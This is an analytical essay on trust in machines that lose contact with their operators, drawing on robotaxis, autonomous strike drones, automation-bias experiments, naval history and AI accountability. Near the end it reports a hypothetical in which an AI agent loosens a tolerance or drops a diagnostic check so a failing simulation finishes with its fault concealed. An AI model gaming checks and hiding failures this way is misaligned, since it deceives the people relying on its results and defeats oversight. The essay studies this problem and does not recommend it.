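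California's utilities commission let Waymo expand across the state in August 2026 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The commission's staff had first asked for more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to its letter (CPUC, 2026). In November another state agency ordered Waymo's cars off freeways, but FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) links that order to construction zones, not lost contact.

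### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, operators lose their links to drones every day. The most common solution is target lock, which keeps a drone on the target its operator has already chosen. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing Business Insider, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He calls target lock very useful and says every system now on the battlefield still has a person in the loop to a large extent.

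How much the software does alone depends on when the link fails. Zhluktenko's example is the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates by satellite and can lose its connection in a steep dive. At 30 metres a second, a drone that loses its link two seconds before impact has 60 metres left to fly, and may well hit the target even if the software does very little. If the link fails 40 seconds before impact, the drone has 1,200 metres left, and the target may drive behind a building before the drone arrives. A single hit rate for all "drones that lost contact" would combine these two cases.

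Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, told Business Insider that its Blaze interceptor destroys itself if it loses contact. The interceptor uses software to find and follow its target, but a person has to confirm the attack.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 involved more delegation, if Ukraine's account is right. Ukrainian forces hid drones in lorries, drove them close to the bases and launched them at parked aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. Ukraine also claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but a few days later US officials put the number nearer 20. Outsiders could check the damage in satellite images. But the images can't show which drones had lost contact, so outsiders can't use them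 to check the claim about AI.

Evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in what it shows. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia, apparently on its way to a petrol station, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Wreckage is better evidence than a press release and could show that a drone carried the necessary software, but without a log it is harder to show that the software chose the target on a particular flight.

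In a Swedish test in January 2026, a drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the start-up Scaleout Systems, searched for a target and attacked it. People had marked the search area on a map, set the limits and told the drone to look for armoured engineering vehicles. The drone ranked what it found, put one of these vehicles at the top, flew there and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

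However, Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone stayed connected and a pilot stood by throughout. The test shows that the drone could complete the attack without instructions, but nobody tried to jam it. BAE's announcement doesn't mention the strike, so much of the detail comes from the company that sells the software. A single success is also consistent with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The test couldn't have measured how often the software picks the wrong vehicle unless other vehicles, such as tractors or ambulances, were in the area.

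Scaleout did cut a link in a later test with the Swedish Air Force. A computer in a laboratory in Uppsala lost contact but went on analysing images, stored its detections and sent them in order of priority when the link returned. The test is useful evidence about reporting after a gap, but the computer did not have to fly an aircraft or attack anything.

None of these accounts gives measured rates of hits or misidentification for drones out of contact. Ukraine's defence ministry said that a company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor's engagement cycle, but this is the share of the work that software does, not the share of attacks that succeed. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and end up threatening civilians or its own side.

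### Why a good record may not travel

Experts who assessed the underwater vehicle Autosub3 thought the same faults would be many times more dangerous under an ice shelf than in open water. A good record in one place is therefore weak evidence that a machine will be safe in another. The best records of machines out of contact come from places where failure rarely harms anyone but the machine's owner.

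Under a glacier or on Mars, the machine usually has the area to itself, and the rocks and ice change little during a mission. Teams spend months planning a handful of missions. If the machine fails, its owner loses an expensive vehicle, but nobody dies. The open ocean is nearly as empty at depth, but less so near the surface.

In a city, other people are close by and respond to what the machine does. San Francisco's stalled cars caused some of the congestion that delayed other traffic, including emergency crews. Unlike Autosub3, each car also shared its software and remote staff with 800 others, so a problem for one quickly became a problem for hundreds.

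A battlefield has all these difficulties, plus an enemy who studies the fallback. If drones lock on to the shape of a tank, the enemy can build plywood tanks or cover real ones, so a hit rate measured in March may be out of date by June even if the drones haven't changed.

### What the records leave out

Logs are also usually lost when the machine is, so the logs that remain make machines look better than they are. Suppose a research team sends vehicles on 100 missions under ice. Ten hit the ice, and four of those never come back. The 96 surviving logs show six collisions, a rate of about 6 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent. They also show the vehicle returning after every collision, though it returned after only six of the ten. The team knows that four vehicles are missing, but it could not tell if they had failed for reasons unrelated to ice.

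A single-use weapon usually destroys its own log, though another drone may film the result. But armies mostly publish videos of hits, so a thousand videos of successful strikes could reflect a success rate of 90 per cent or 10 per cent.

Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record entirely. The Fire Scout flight was hard to hide because the aircraft entered airspace that civilian controllers watch. But a navy has no reason to announce that its undersea vehicle strayed from its area during a silent patrol, and outsiders may never know that the patrol took place.

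To judge a type of drone that attacks after losing contact, an army would need to know how many drones it launched, how many lost contact and how far from the target, what each of those then hit, and what else nearby each could have hit by mistake. The army could collect much of this on a test range by recording data on board, fitting dummy warheads and putting civilian vehicles among the targets, but on a battlefield someone would have to inspect the strike sites.

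## How well people supervise and trust a machine they see only at intervals

Few operators have good records of how often a machine fails while out of contact, so most judge it by what they saw while the link worked. They tend to assume that a person with a working link really controls the machine, and that someone who sees it only at intervals can still tell how reliable it is. Psychologists and engineers have tested parts of both assumptions, but seldom with a link that fails.

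### What a working link allows

An operator can stop a machine only if there is time. If the rescue drone is flying at 10 metres a second towards a helicopter that approaches at 40, and its camera first picks up the helicopter at 500 metres, they will meet in ten seconds. With a round-trip delay of 3.5 seconds, as in Black's trials, the operator has at most 6.5 seconds to notice the helicopter, choose a response and send it, and the drone then needs time to move.

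An alert operator might just manage this with one drone. But an operator who watches four drones in turn, for 15 seconds each, leaves each one unwatched for 45 seconds of every minute, even if the link never fails. Three times in four, the operator is watching another drone when the helicopter appears, and then takes 22.5 seconds on average to look back.

Watching a single drone is hard too if nothing happens for long periods. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this kind of watching for Britain's air force in the 1940s, because radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour. Someone who supervises a reliable machine also spends most of the time waiting for a rare event, although a drone operator has more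 to look at than a dial.

People who have been watching passively can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an automated adviser, then made the adviser fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from doing the task to watching it.

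Mary Cummings described a related result at the National Academies workshop in 2018, from a "limited experiment" that compared supervisory control of an army drone with manual control. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. When uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident, it could slow things down, though no more than manual control did. The workshop's proceedings give no number of participants and no response times, so the result is only a rough indication, but it suggests that an operator flying by hand would not have coped better with the accident.

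Cummings also mentioned an approach from the company Aurora Flight Sciences, which would give dull work to a robot and bring in a person when uncertainty is greatest. This makes good use of the person's judgement, but the person starts with little recent experience of the situation and cannot step in at all if the link has failed.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound.

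*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

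In the five easier rounds, participants could check every suggestion against a picture guide. The public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. But these percentages include trials in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, the rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

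The cadets had also done better in practice, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, which is little better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for this difference. They suspect that the cadets' training helped, but the groups differed in other ways too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI.

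Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the advice. It is based on nearly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. According to the paper, the measure also can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

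Rejecting correct information from a machine can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, even though the system was working and they had not lost contact with it.

The experiment may understate automation bias in practice, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An operator who sees the machine's proposal first has no earlier answer to defend. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, which are the more likely mistake when contact is lost. An operator who has learned that silence means all is well may take too long to notice when it no longer does.

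A lost link matters more when the operator would have caught more of the machine's errors. Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong object in 10 of every 200 attacks it proposes. An operator who catches 90 per cent of these errors lets one through, so losing the link makes wrongful attacks ten times as frequent. An operator who catches half lets five through, so losing the link doubles the rate. In general, if the operator catches a fraction *c* of the errors, losing the link multiplies the errors that get through by 1 ÷ (1 − *c*).

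We can't calculate *c* from Kahn and colleagues' rates, because participants who ignored the AI could still be wrong on their own. Waymo's account of its remote workers didn't include *c* either. Anyone who wants to show that a person on a live link keeps a machine safe has to measure *c*, preferably late in a long shift and with errors the operator isn't expecting.

### When trust matches reliability

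Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is at a given task. An operator over-trusts a machine when they think it more reliable than it is, and under-trusts it when they think it less reliable. The same operator can do both, for example by overestimating how well a drone recognises people and underestimating how well it flies home.

Miscalibrated trust does most harm when it changes a decision. If a successful mission gains *B* and a failed one loses *C*, sending the machine out alone is worthwhile when its chance of success is above *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If failure loses 19 times as much as success gains, that chance must be above 95 per cent.

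| | True success rate | What the operator believes | Decision | Average result per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 90% | 98% | Send it | A loss of 1.0 × *B* |
| Under-trust | 98% | 90% | Keep it back | A missed gain of 0.6 × *B* |

Over-trust has worse consequences in this example, but under-trust is harder to correct, because an operator who never uses a good machine doesn't see the successes that would change the decision. An operator who keeps sending out a poor machine will eventually see it fail. Loss of contact makes over-trust harder to correct too, since a machine may fail out of sight and come back looking as if it had done well.

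A machine's good record can lead people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom seems worth the effort. Supervisors are therefore likely to be least prepared for failures in the most reliable machines.

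People can also base their trust on what they know about a machine's testing. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the extensively tested advisers, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the "tested" advisers were no more accurate, because whether each suggestion was right was random. Relying on such a label is sensible only if somebody has tested the machine honestly and in relevant conditions.

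### Three minutes without an answer

Experiments that cut the link are rare. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) reports one with 22 people in a former department store in Bristol. Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. Participants scanned codes with a tablet, and some codes required them to call a robot over and wait while it scanned the same spot. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes but continued their own rounds of the room. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, then responded to each call with "Robot is unavailable".

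*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), a second paper on the experiment, reports that participants who had lost contact with their robots afterwards rated their trust at 60.5 per cent on average, compared with 81.1 per cent among those who had not. The first group had started at 73.3 per cent, and its fall was too small to be statistically significant with so few participants. Part of the gap arose because trust rose among participants whose robots kept answering.

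The interruption also changed what people did. Those who lost contact sent about 35 messages each, compared with 12 in the other group, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds instead of 6 minutes 15 seconds. They scanned more codes alone but completed about as many joint tasks with the robots, apparently because most went back to those tasks when contact returned. They trusted the robots less but used them nearly as much because the job required it.

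Participants explained the robots' silence in very different ways. Some assumed a signal fault, some thought the robots had more important work, and others called them rude or selfish. One first suspected a communications error, then wondered after three or four failed calls whether the robot had an "integrity issue". This fits Sarter and Woods's warning about automation that gives little feedback. The wording on the tablet probably added to the confusion, because "unavailable" could describe either a broken link or a refusal.

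Regaining contact alone didn't fully restore trust. One participant said they would go back to "half trust", knowing that the robot could suddenly cut out. Most thought proper communication or an explanation could repair the trust. A rescue drone's first report after a gap could therefore state when the link failed, what the drone did in the meantime and, if the software can tell, why the link failed.

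The experiment was small, and hidden operators drove the robots, though no participant seems to have guessed this. Participants were also in the same room as the robots and could often see them even when they could not command them. An operator whose drone has vanished behind a ridge has less information, and might worry more or assume that the drone is following its plan.

Another experiment suggests that a machine's requests for help also affect trust. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) modelled people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a second task. Their trust tended to rise when the robot asked for help and to fall after they interrupted it. A request shows the supervisor that the robot can detect at least some of its own difficulties. A robot that is out of contact can't ask for help, but it can record when it would have asked and include this in its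 report.

### A model of trust that updates between reports

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tried to predict a supervisor's trust from how well a machine performs, so that an interface could estimate trust without constantly asking about it. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated formation of robots that searched a square 50 kilometres across for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the formation out to search faster or draw it in to detect survivors more reliably. They did subtractions in spare moments and reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points.

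In simplified form, the model calculates trust at the next step as

*T*(next) = *A* × *T*(now) + *B* × *P* + *G*

*T* is trust, from 0 to 100 per cent. *P* compares the rate at which the robots have recently found survivors with a benchmark based on their average rate so far. *A* sets how much earlier trust carries over, *B* sets the influence of performance, and *G* is a constant. *A*, *B* and *G* have one set of values when performance is below the benchmark and another otherwise. The model can therefore represent people who lose trust faster than they gain it, which it couldn't do with a single set of values. Extra rules keep trust within its limits.

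Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their values of *A*.

| Group | Share | How their trust changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | At similar speeds in both directions |
| Pessimistic | 33% | Quick to lose, slow to gain |
| Optimistic | 8% | Quick to gain, slow to lose |

For the pessimistic group, *A* is 0.988 when performance is poor and 0.997 when it is good, so earlier trust loses 1.2 per cent of its influence at each step when performance is poor and 0.3 per cent when it is good. The group models predicted the later trust of pessimists and optimists better than a single model of everyone did.

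The shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 of the 51, and four people are too few to say much about optimists. The pessimistic group's negative *B* is also hard to believe, because in the model it means that a faster rate of rescue lowers their trust. There was probably too little data to estimate each value separately. The finding that people differ in how they respond to good and bad news is more reliable than the particular numbers.

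The model handles intermittent communication through event-triggered sampling, which means the system sends an update only when something has changed by more than a set amount. A supervisor who receives no update can therefore infer that little has changed, but only while the link works. Williams and colleagues didn't test what happens when the link fails, and their simulation paused for a trust report if a participant had gone 45 seconds without giving one. The model shows how trust may respond to updates, but not what happens to it during an hour without any.

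If trust falls more after a bad report than it rises after a good one, the timing of reports could matter. Suppose an operator's trust rises 2 points after a good report and falls 10 after a bad one, and a drone does ten tasks and fails at one. If the drone reports each task separately, trust rises by 8 points (9 × 2 − 10). If it sends a single report after a long gap, and the operator treats any report that includes a failure as bad, trust falls by 10 points, even though the drone's record is the same.

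Such an operator's trust also fails to match the drone's reliability, even after many separate reports. If the drone succeeds 90 per cent of the time, trust rises by an average of 0.8 points per task until it is nearly complete, but at 80 per cent it falls by an average of 0.4 points per task towards zero. A running count of successes and failures for each kind of task would be a better guide than the operator's changing impression.

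### What officers and the public tell surveys

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. On the five-point scale the officers used, where 3 is neutral, these averages are about 3.4 and 3.7. Trust was also lower for manually operated systems than for shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust.

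Civilian deaths and precision affected trust more than full autonomy did. A system that caused the most civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with one that caused almost none, over three times the effect of full autonomy. Very high precision raised trust by 0.11. Full autonomy lowered trust most when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that left no human to hold accountable.

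Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's account of the survey for a wider audience, says that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they don't represent the US military as a whole. He put the same questions to nearly 500 students training to become officers at universities across the country. The students were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is a reason to be cautious about treating West Point cadets as typical of young officers.

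Each description in the survey told officers how precise the system was, how many civilians it killed and how much it contributed to the mission, which a commander usually doesn't know while a weapon is out of contact. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but officers who already know the results have much less to predict. He also accepts that a questionnaire can't reproduce the tiredness and anxiety of a crisis.

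The public makes a similar distinction between levels of control. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, in which the AI supported decisions, acted with a person in the loop or acted autonomously. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

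But that is support for a policy, which can differ from trust in a machine. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but found that they supported it more. Some may regard military AI as dangerous and still think their country needs it. The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial in general, which is unlikely to reflect knowledge of how any particular weapon behaves when it loses contact.

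*Trust* can also mean more than one thing within a single survey. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) therefore measured the US public's trust in a system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust.

Stated trust of any kind is a poor substitute for watching what people do. West Point cadets and the public reported almost identical trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the public was more than twice as likely to accept its wrong answers. In Bristol, people with unresponsive robots reported much lower trust but did about as much joint work with them. Reliance also depends on workload, orders and the alternatives. A commander may send a drone she distrusts because the only alternative is a soldier, and a busy operator may approve proposals from a system he would criticise in a questionnaire.

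### What a run of successes can prove

An operator who can't watch a machine can at least count how often it succeeds. Suppose every mission has the same chance *p* of failure, and no mission affects another. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

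(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Missions without a failure | 3 ÷ *n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 60 missions without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 5 per cent. It may be much lower, but the results alone don't show that. For the mission that needed a 95 per cent chance of success, 60 successes are only just enough. By the exact calculation, it takes 59 missions to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent if none fails, and 93 if one does.

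The research vehicle ABE survived 221 dives. If the dives were alike, that record is still consistent with a 1.4 per cent chance of loss on each one. At that rate, the chance of losing the vehicle within 50 more dives is about half.

The count is reliable only if people notice the failures. An operator may record a success when a vehicle returns on time, even if it crossed a shipping lane that it should have avoided. If inspectors detect only half of all failures, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent after 60 missions with no recorded failures. Logs and independent tracking are most useful for missions that nobody could watch.

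The bound also holds only for conditions like those tested, and a major software update may require starting the count again. Knowledge of how the machine works can partly make up for limited test evidence, as the experts' study of Autosub3's faults did, but it adds the experts' uncertainty.

For a machine that may lose contact, the total number of missions can be especially misleading. If the link failed on only six of the 60 missions, the record contains only six tests of what the machine does alone. Six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. Testers can deliberately cut the link at different points in the mission until they have enough cases to estimate the failure rate more precisely.

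## How a machine out of contact differs from a human subordinate

When a commander sends a young officer out of radio range, he relies on her training, her reputation and the expectation that she will cope much as he would, rather than on a record of 60 missions without a failure. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School think a commander can trust an unmanned vehicle on similar grounds. They point out that naval leaders often have to answer for units they can hardly contact, and that this duty doesn't change when the unit is a machine.

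### What the Naval Postgraduate School asks of either

The group sets three conditions for a subordinate, whether human or machine. It must have qualified for the task. It must understand the order and either acknowledge it or report that it can't comply. While it works, it must recognise how the task is going, including whether it has failed and whether its constraints still hold.

Machines have a clear advantage in qualifying because testing one vehicle also tests the software of every identical copy, whereas a navy learns nothing about one sailor by testing another. But a sailor knows far more than her certificate covers. A lookout who trained in the Baltic will recognise a fishing boat in the Gulf, and will realise that people waving from it may want help. Examiners don't test sailors on such things because every candidate knows them, but they have to test a machine on them.

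An officer who reads back an order to search area A shows that she heard it correctly. She may also question the order because the current will have carried the wreckage into area B. A vehicle's acknowledgement can show that its orders arrived unaltered and that it has the equipment they call for, but neither check would reveal the problem with the current. The vehicle can be said to understand the order only if "understand" means being able to carry it out.

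People aren't obviously better than machines at recognising their own failures. Navigators have run ships aground while certain of their position. A person may also know about a failure and hide it, which a vehicle that follows written orders has no reason to do. But the vehicle's software can report a false success, for example when it mistakes a rock for its target.

The group accepts one large difference, which is that a person who can't complete a task can ask for guidance or use her judgement, whereas a robot needs an order for each failure. If its sampler jams, the group's vehicle goes to its recovery position, so the commander loses the sample but knows where the vehicle will go. A sailor in a boat might lower a bucket on a rope instead, but she might also spend three hours taking the sampler apart and miss the rendezvous.

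### The trust behind mission command

Armies that practise mission command want subordinates who can work out for themselves how to achieve an order's purpose, and they spend years preparing them. US Army doctrine lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles of mission command. Commanders and subordinates have usually attended similar schools, trained together and argued about past exercises, so an order can leave a lot unsaid.

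A lieutenant who departs from her orders also needs to trust her commander to support a sensible decision that turns out badly. If she expects a court martial, she will follow the order even when it no longer makes sense. A machine does not need this reassurance, but it lacks the shared experience that lets a commander predict how a subordinate will fill the gaps in an order.

A navy can also train its officers not to fill gaps in their orders. *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"*, in The National Interest, describes Andrew Gordon's history of the Victorian Royal Navy, which became so centralised and insistent on obedience that its commanders "might well implement insane orders".

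In June 1893, off the coast of what is now Lebanon, Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon ordered the two columns of his fleet, which were 1,200 yards apart, to turn towards each other. The leading ships each needed about 800 yards to turn round, or about 1,600 together. Tryon led one column and Rear-Admiral Albert Markham led the other. Markham hesitated, but obeyed after Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for. His ship rammed Tryon's flagship, HMS *Victoria*, and 358 men died, including Tryon.

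Markham was in full contact with his commander and could see the danger. An unmanned ship would have abandoned the turn if somebody had programmed it to keep a minimum distance from other ships and no admiral could override that constraint. Whether a machine makes a better subordinate therefore depends partly on the people it replaces, and it compares well with officers who have learned only to obey.

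### Captains the Admiralty couldn't see

A subordinate who is out of sight raises worries beyond obedience. Economists describe the wider difficulty as a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a navy, gives a task to an agent, such as a captain, who knows more about the situation and may want something different. Before the appointment, the principal can't easily tell whether a captain is brave or only talks bravely. Afterwards, it can't see what he does, a problem economists call hidden action. The principal can choose agents carefully, reward results, monitor behaviour and punish misconduct.

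In the age of sail, Britain's Admiralty had to delegate to captains it couldn't contact, trust them and hold them accountable. A captain could be away for months with a very expensive warship. He might look for the enemy, keep his ship out of danger or chase merchant vessels for profit, and the Admiralty would hear about it weeks later, mostly from him.

In *The British Navy Rules*, Allen (2002) explains many of the navy's rules as answers to this problem. Captains received prize money, a share of the value of the ships they captured, which gave them a reason to fight. Fighting in a line let captains see whether their neighbours were holding back. Promotion depended heavily on patrons, and Allen argues that this gave senior officers a way to supervise and discipline their juniors.

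Punishment could be severe. Admiral John Byng failed to relieve the British garrison on Minorca in 1756. A court martial found that he had not done his utmost, and a firing squad shot him aboard a Royal Navy ship the following March.

A simple inequality shows why visibility matters so much. Suppose a captain gains *g* by avoiding a battle and loses *L* if the Admiralty finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Fear of punishment is enough to make him fight if

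*q* × *L* > *g*

In a hypothetical case where avoiding a battle is worth £100 to a naval officer and dismissal would cost him £2,000, he will fight as long as he thinks the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. Distance lowers that chance. A navy can compensate with harsher penalties, more witnesses, or prize money that makes avoiding battle less attractive.

In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2005) doubts that the rules were so well designed. He argues that many of them served powerful people inside the navy, and he sees the rules as a bargain among self-interested people, whether or not it helped the fleet. Admirals took a third of their captains' prize money. Pursers, who managed a ship's supplies, had accepted ways of enriching themselves. Captains had to bribe dockyard officials to get repairs done on time and buy their own gunpowder if they wanted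 enough of it.

Allen replied in the comments that he had tested his theory, not just fitted a story to the rules. He wrote that it also explained why privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade) didn't have the same rules, why the navy never sold commissions as the army did, and why the rules disappeared in the nineteenth century. Farrell drew much of his evidence from Patrick O'Brian's novels, which are a weak basis for a historical claim. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because a rule can both help to control captains and enrich admirals.

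Farrell's point is still useful for unmanned vehicles. Replacing the captain with software removes the captain's self-interest, but not that of the people ashore. The principal still has to monitor them, because a manufacturer gains from a good test report and an officer who championed the vehicle gains from a successful first deployment.

### Partners with aims of their own

Governments have less control over partner forces than over their own captains. In September 2015, rebels whom the United States had trained and equipped to fight Islamic State in Syria gave six pickup trucks and some of their ammunition to a suspected go-between for the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, in return for safe passage. The Pentagon denied the first reports and confirmed them only after the rebels told US forces about the handover. Washington could cut off the rebels' supplies but couldn't court-martial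 them, and they stood to save their lives by making the deal.

An unmanned vehicle won't trade its ammunition for safe passage, as a human subordinate might, so it is much more reliable in this respect, although an enemy can still capture it.

Sometimes the problem lies with the principal, who chooses an agent willing to behave badly. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people choosing an agent to share out money for them tended to pick the agents who would give the least away. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites the experiment as evidence that delegation can make people less generous. A government may similarly work through a militia because the militia will do things that the government's own army would refuse to do, and weak control over the militia is then part of the attraction.

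A regular chain of command doesn't guarantee refusal either. In March 1968, US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Most of those who received the order obeyed it. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. These acts of conscience saved some people. The Army first reported the killings as a victory over enemy fighters, and the public learned the truth only in November 1969.

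### Submarines with nobody to ask

Britain's most serious delegation is to submarine commanders who may have no one left to answer to. The country keeps at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles on patrol under radio silence. Each prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines, who may read it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public has never seen one. A letter can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to use their own judgement, among other options.

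An engineer could program a machine to retaliate or not, but telling a naval commander to use their own judgement makes sense only if the prime minister believes that judgement is worth relying on. Even the simpler instructions require somebody to decide whether the government has gone, when a faulty aerial might be the only cause of the silence. The commander would also be deciding after the institutions that could punish a wrong decision had disappeared, so the prime minister has to rely on how the navy selected and trained the commander, and on a crew whose cooperation the commander needs.

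The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows how badly isolation can affect a crew, and how a crew can recover. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped small explosive charges to try to force B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't ask Moscow whether a war had started.

*The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) prints a recollection of what happened next. Savitsky shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then he controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

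In the recollection that Mozgovoi prints, Savitsky, the submarine's captain, calms down and makes the final decision himself. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, as helping Savitsky avoid a potentially catastrophic mistake. It also notes that the episode has inspired many sensationalist accounts. Popular versions often have Arkhipov saving the world with a single veto.

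Conditions on board the Soviet submarines made a mistake more likely. Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. The National Security Archive (2012) also describes extreme temperatures on the submarines. A machine wouldn't have suffered from heat, exhaustion or wounded pride.

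A machine in Savitsky's place would have acted according to its orders. If they had forbidden it to fire without a code from Moscow, it would have held fire no matter how many charges exploded. If they had allowed it to defend itself when under attack, explosions close to the hull could have met that condition. To prevent that, somebody would have had to foresee that an enemy might use explosives as a signal. Savitsky apparently hadn't foreseen this, but he could change his mind before he fired.

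One escape is little evidence of how often people make the right decision in such conditions, especially since historians might not have survived to compare the accounts if Savitsky had fired.

### Sanctions that don't reach the machine

Savitsky's outburst also shows a limit to punishment as a deterrent, since a man who expects to die within minutes has little reason to fear a court martial. But for most people out of contact, the prospect of having to explain themselves later affects what they do.

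DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that accountability is the main difference between delegating to a person and delegating to an AI system. In his example, an AI agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could loosen a numerical tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, which would let the simulation finish but conceal the fault. A scientist who did this knowingly would risk her reputation and her access to the computer, and she would be aware of that risk before she acted.

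The agent has no career, professional standing or freedom to lose. People can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben classes this as engineering feedback. Such feedback changes the system or its surroundings, though the system had no personal stake when it selected the action. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch he calls "accountability asymmetry".

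In the earlier inequality, *L* is zero for the machine, so raising the chance of discovery does not deter it. Monitoring still helps, but only because engineers can use what they find to correct the next version.

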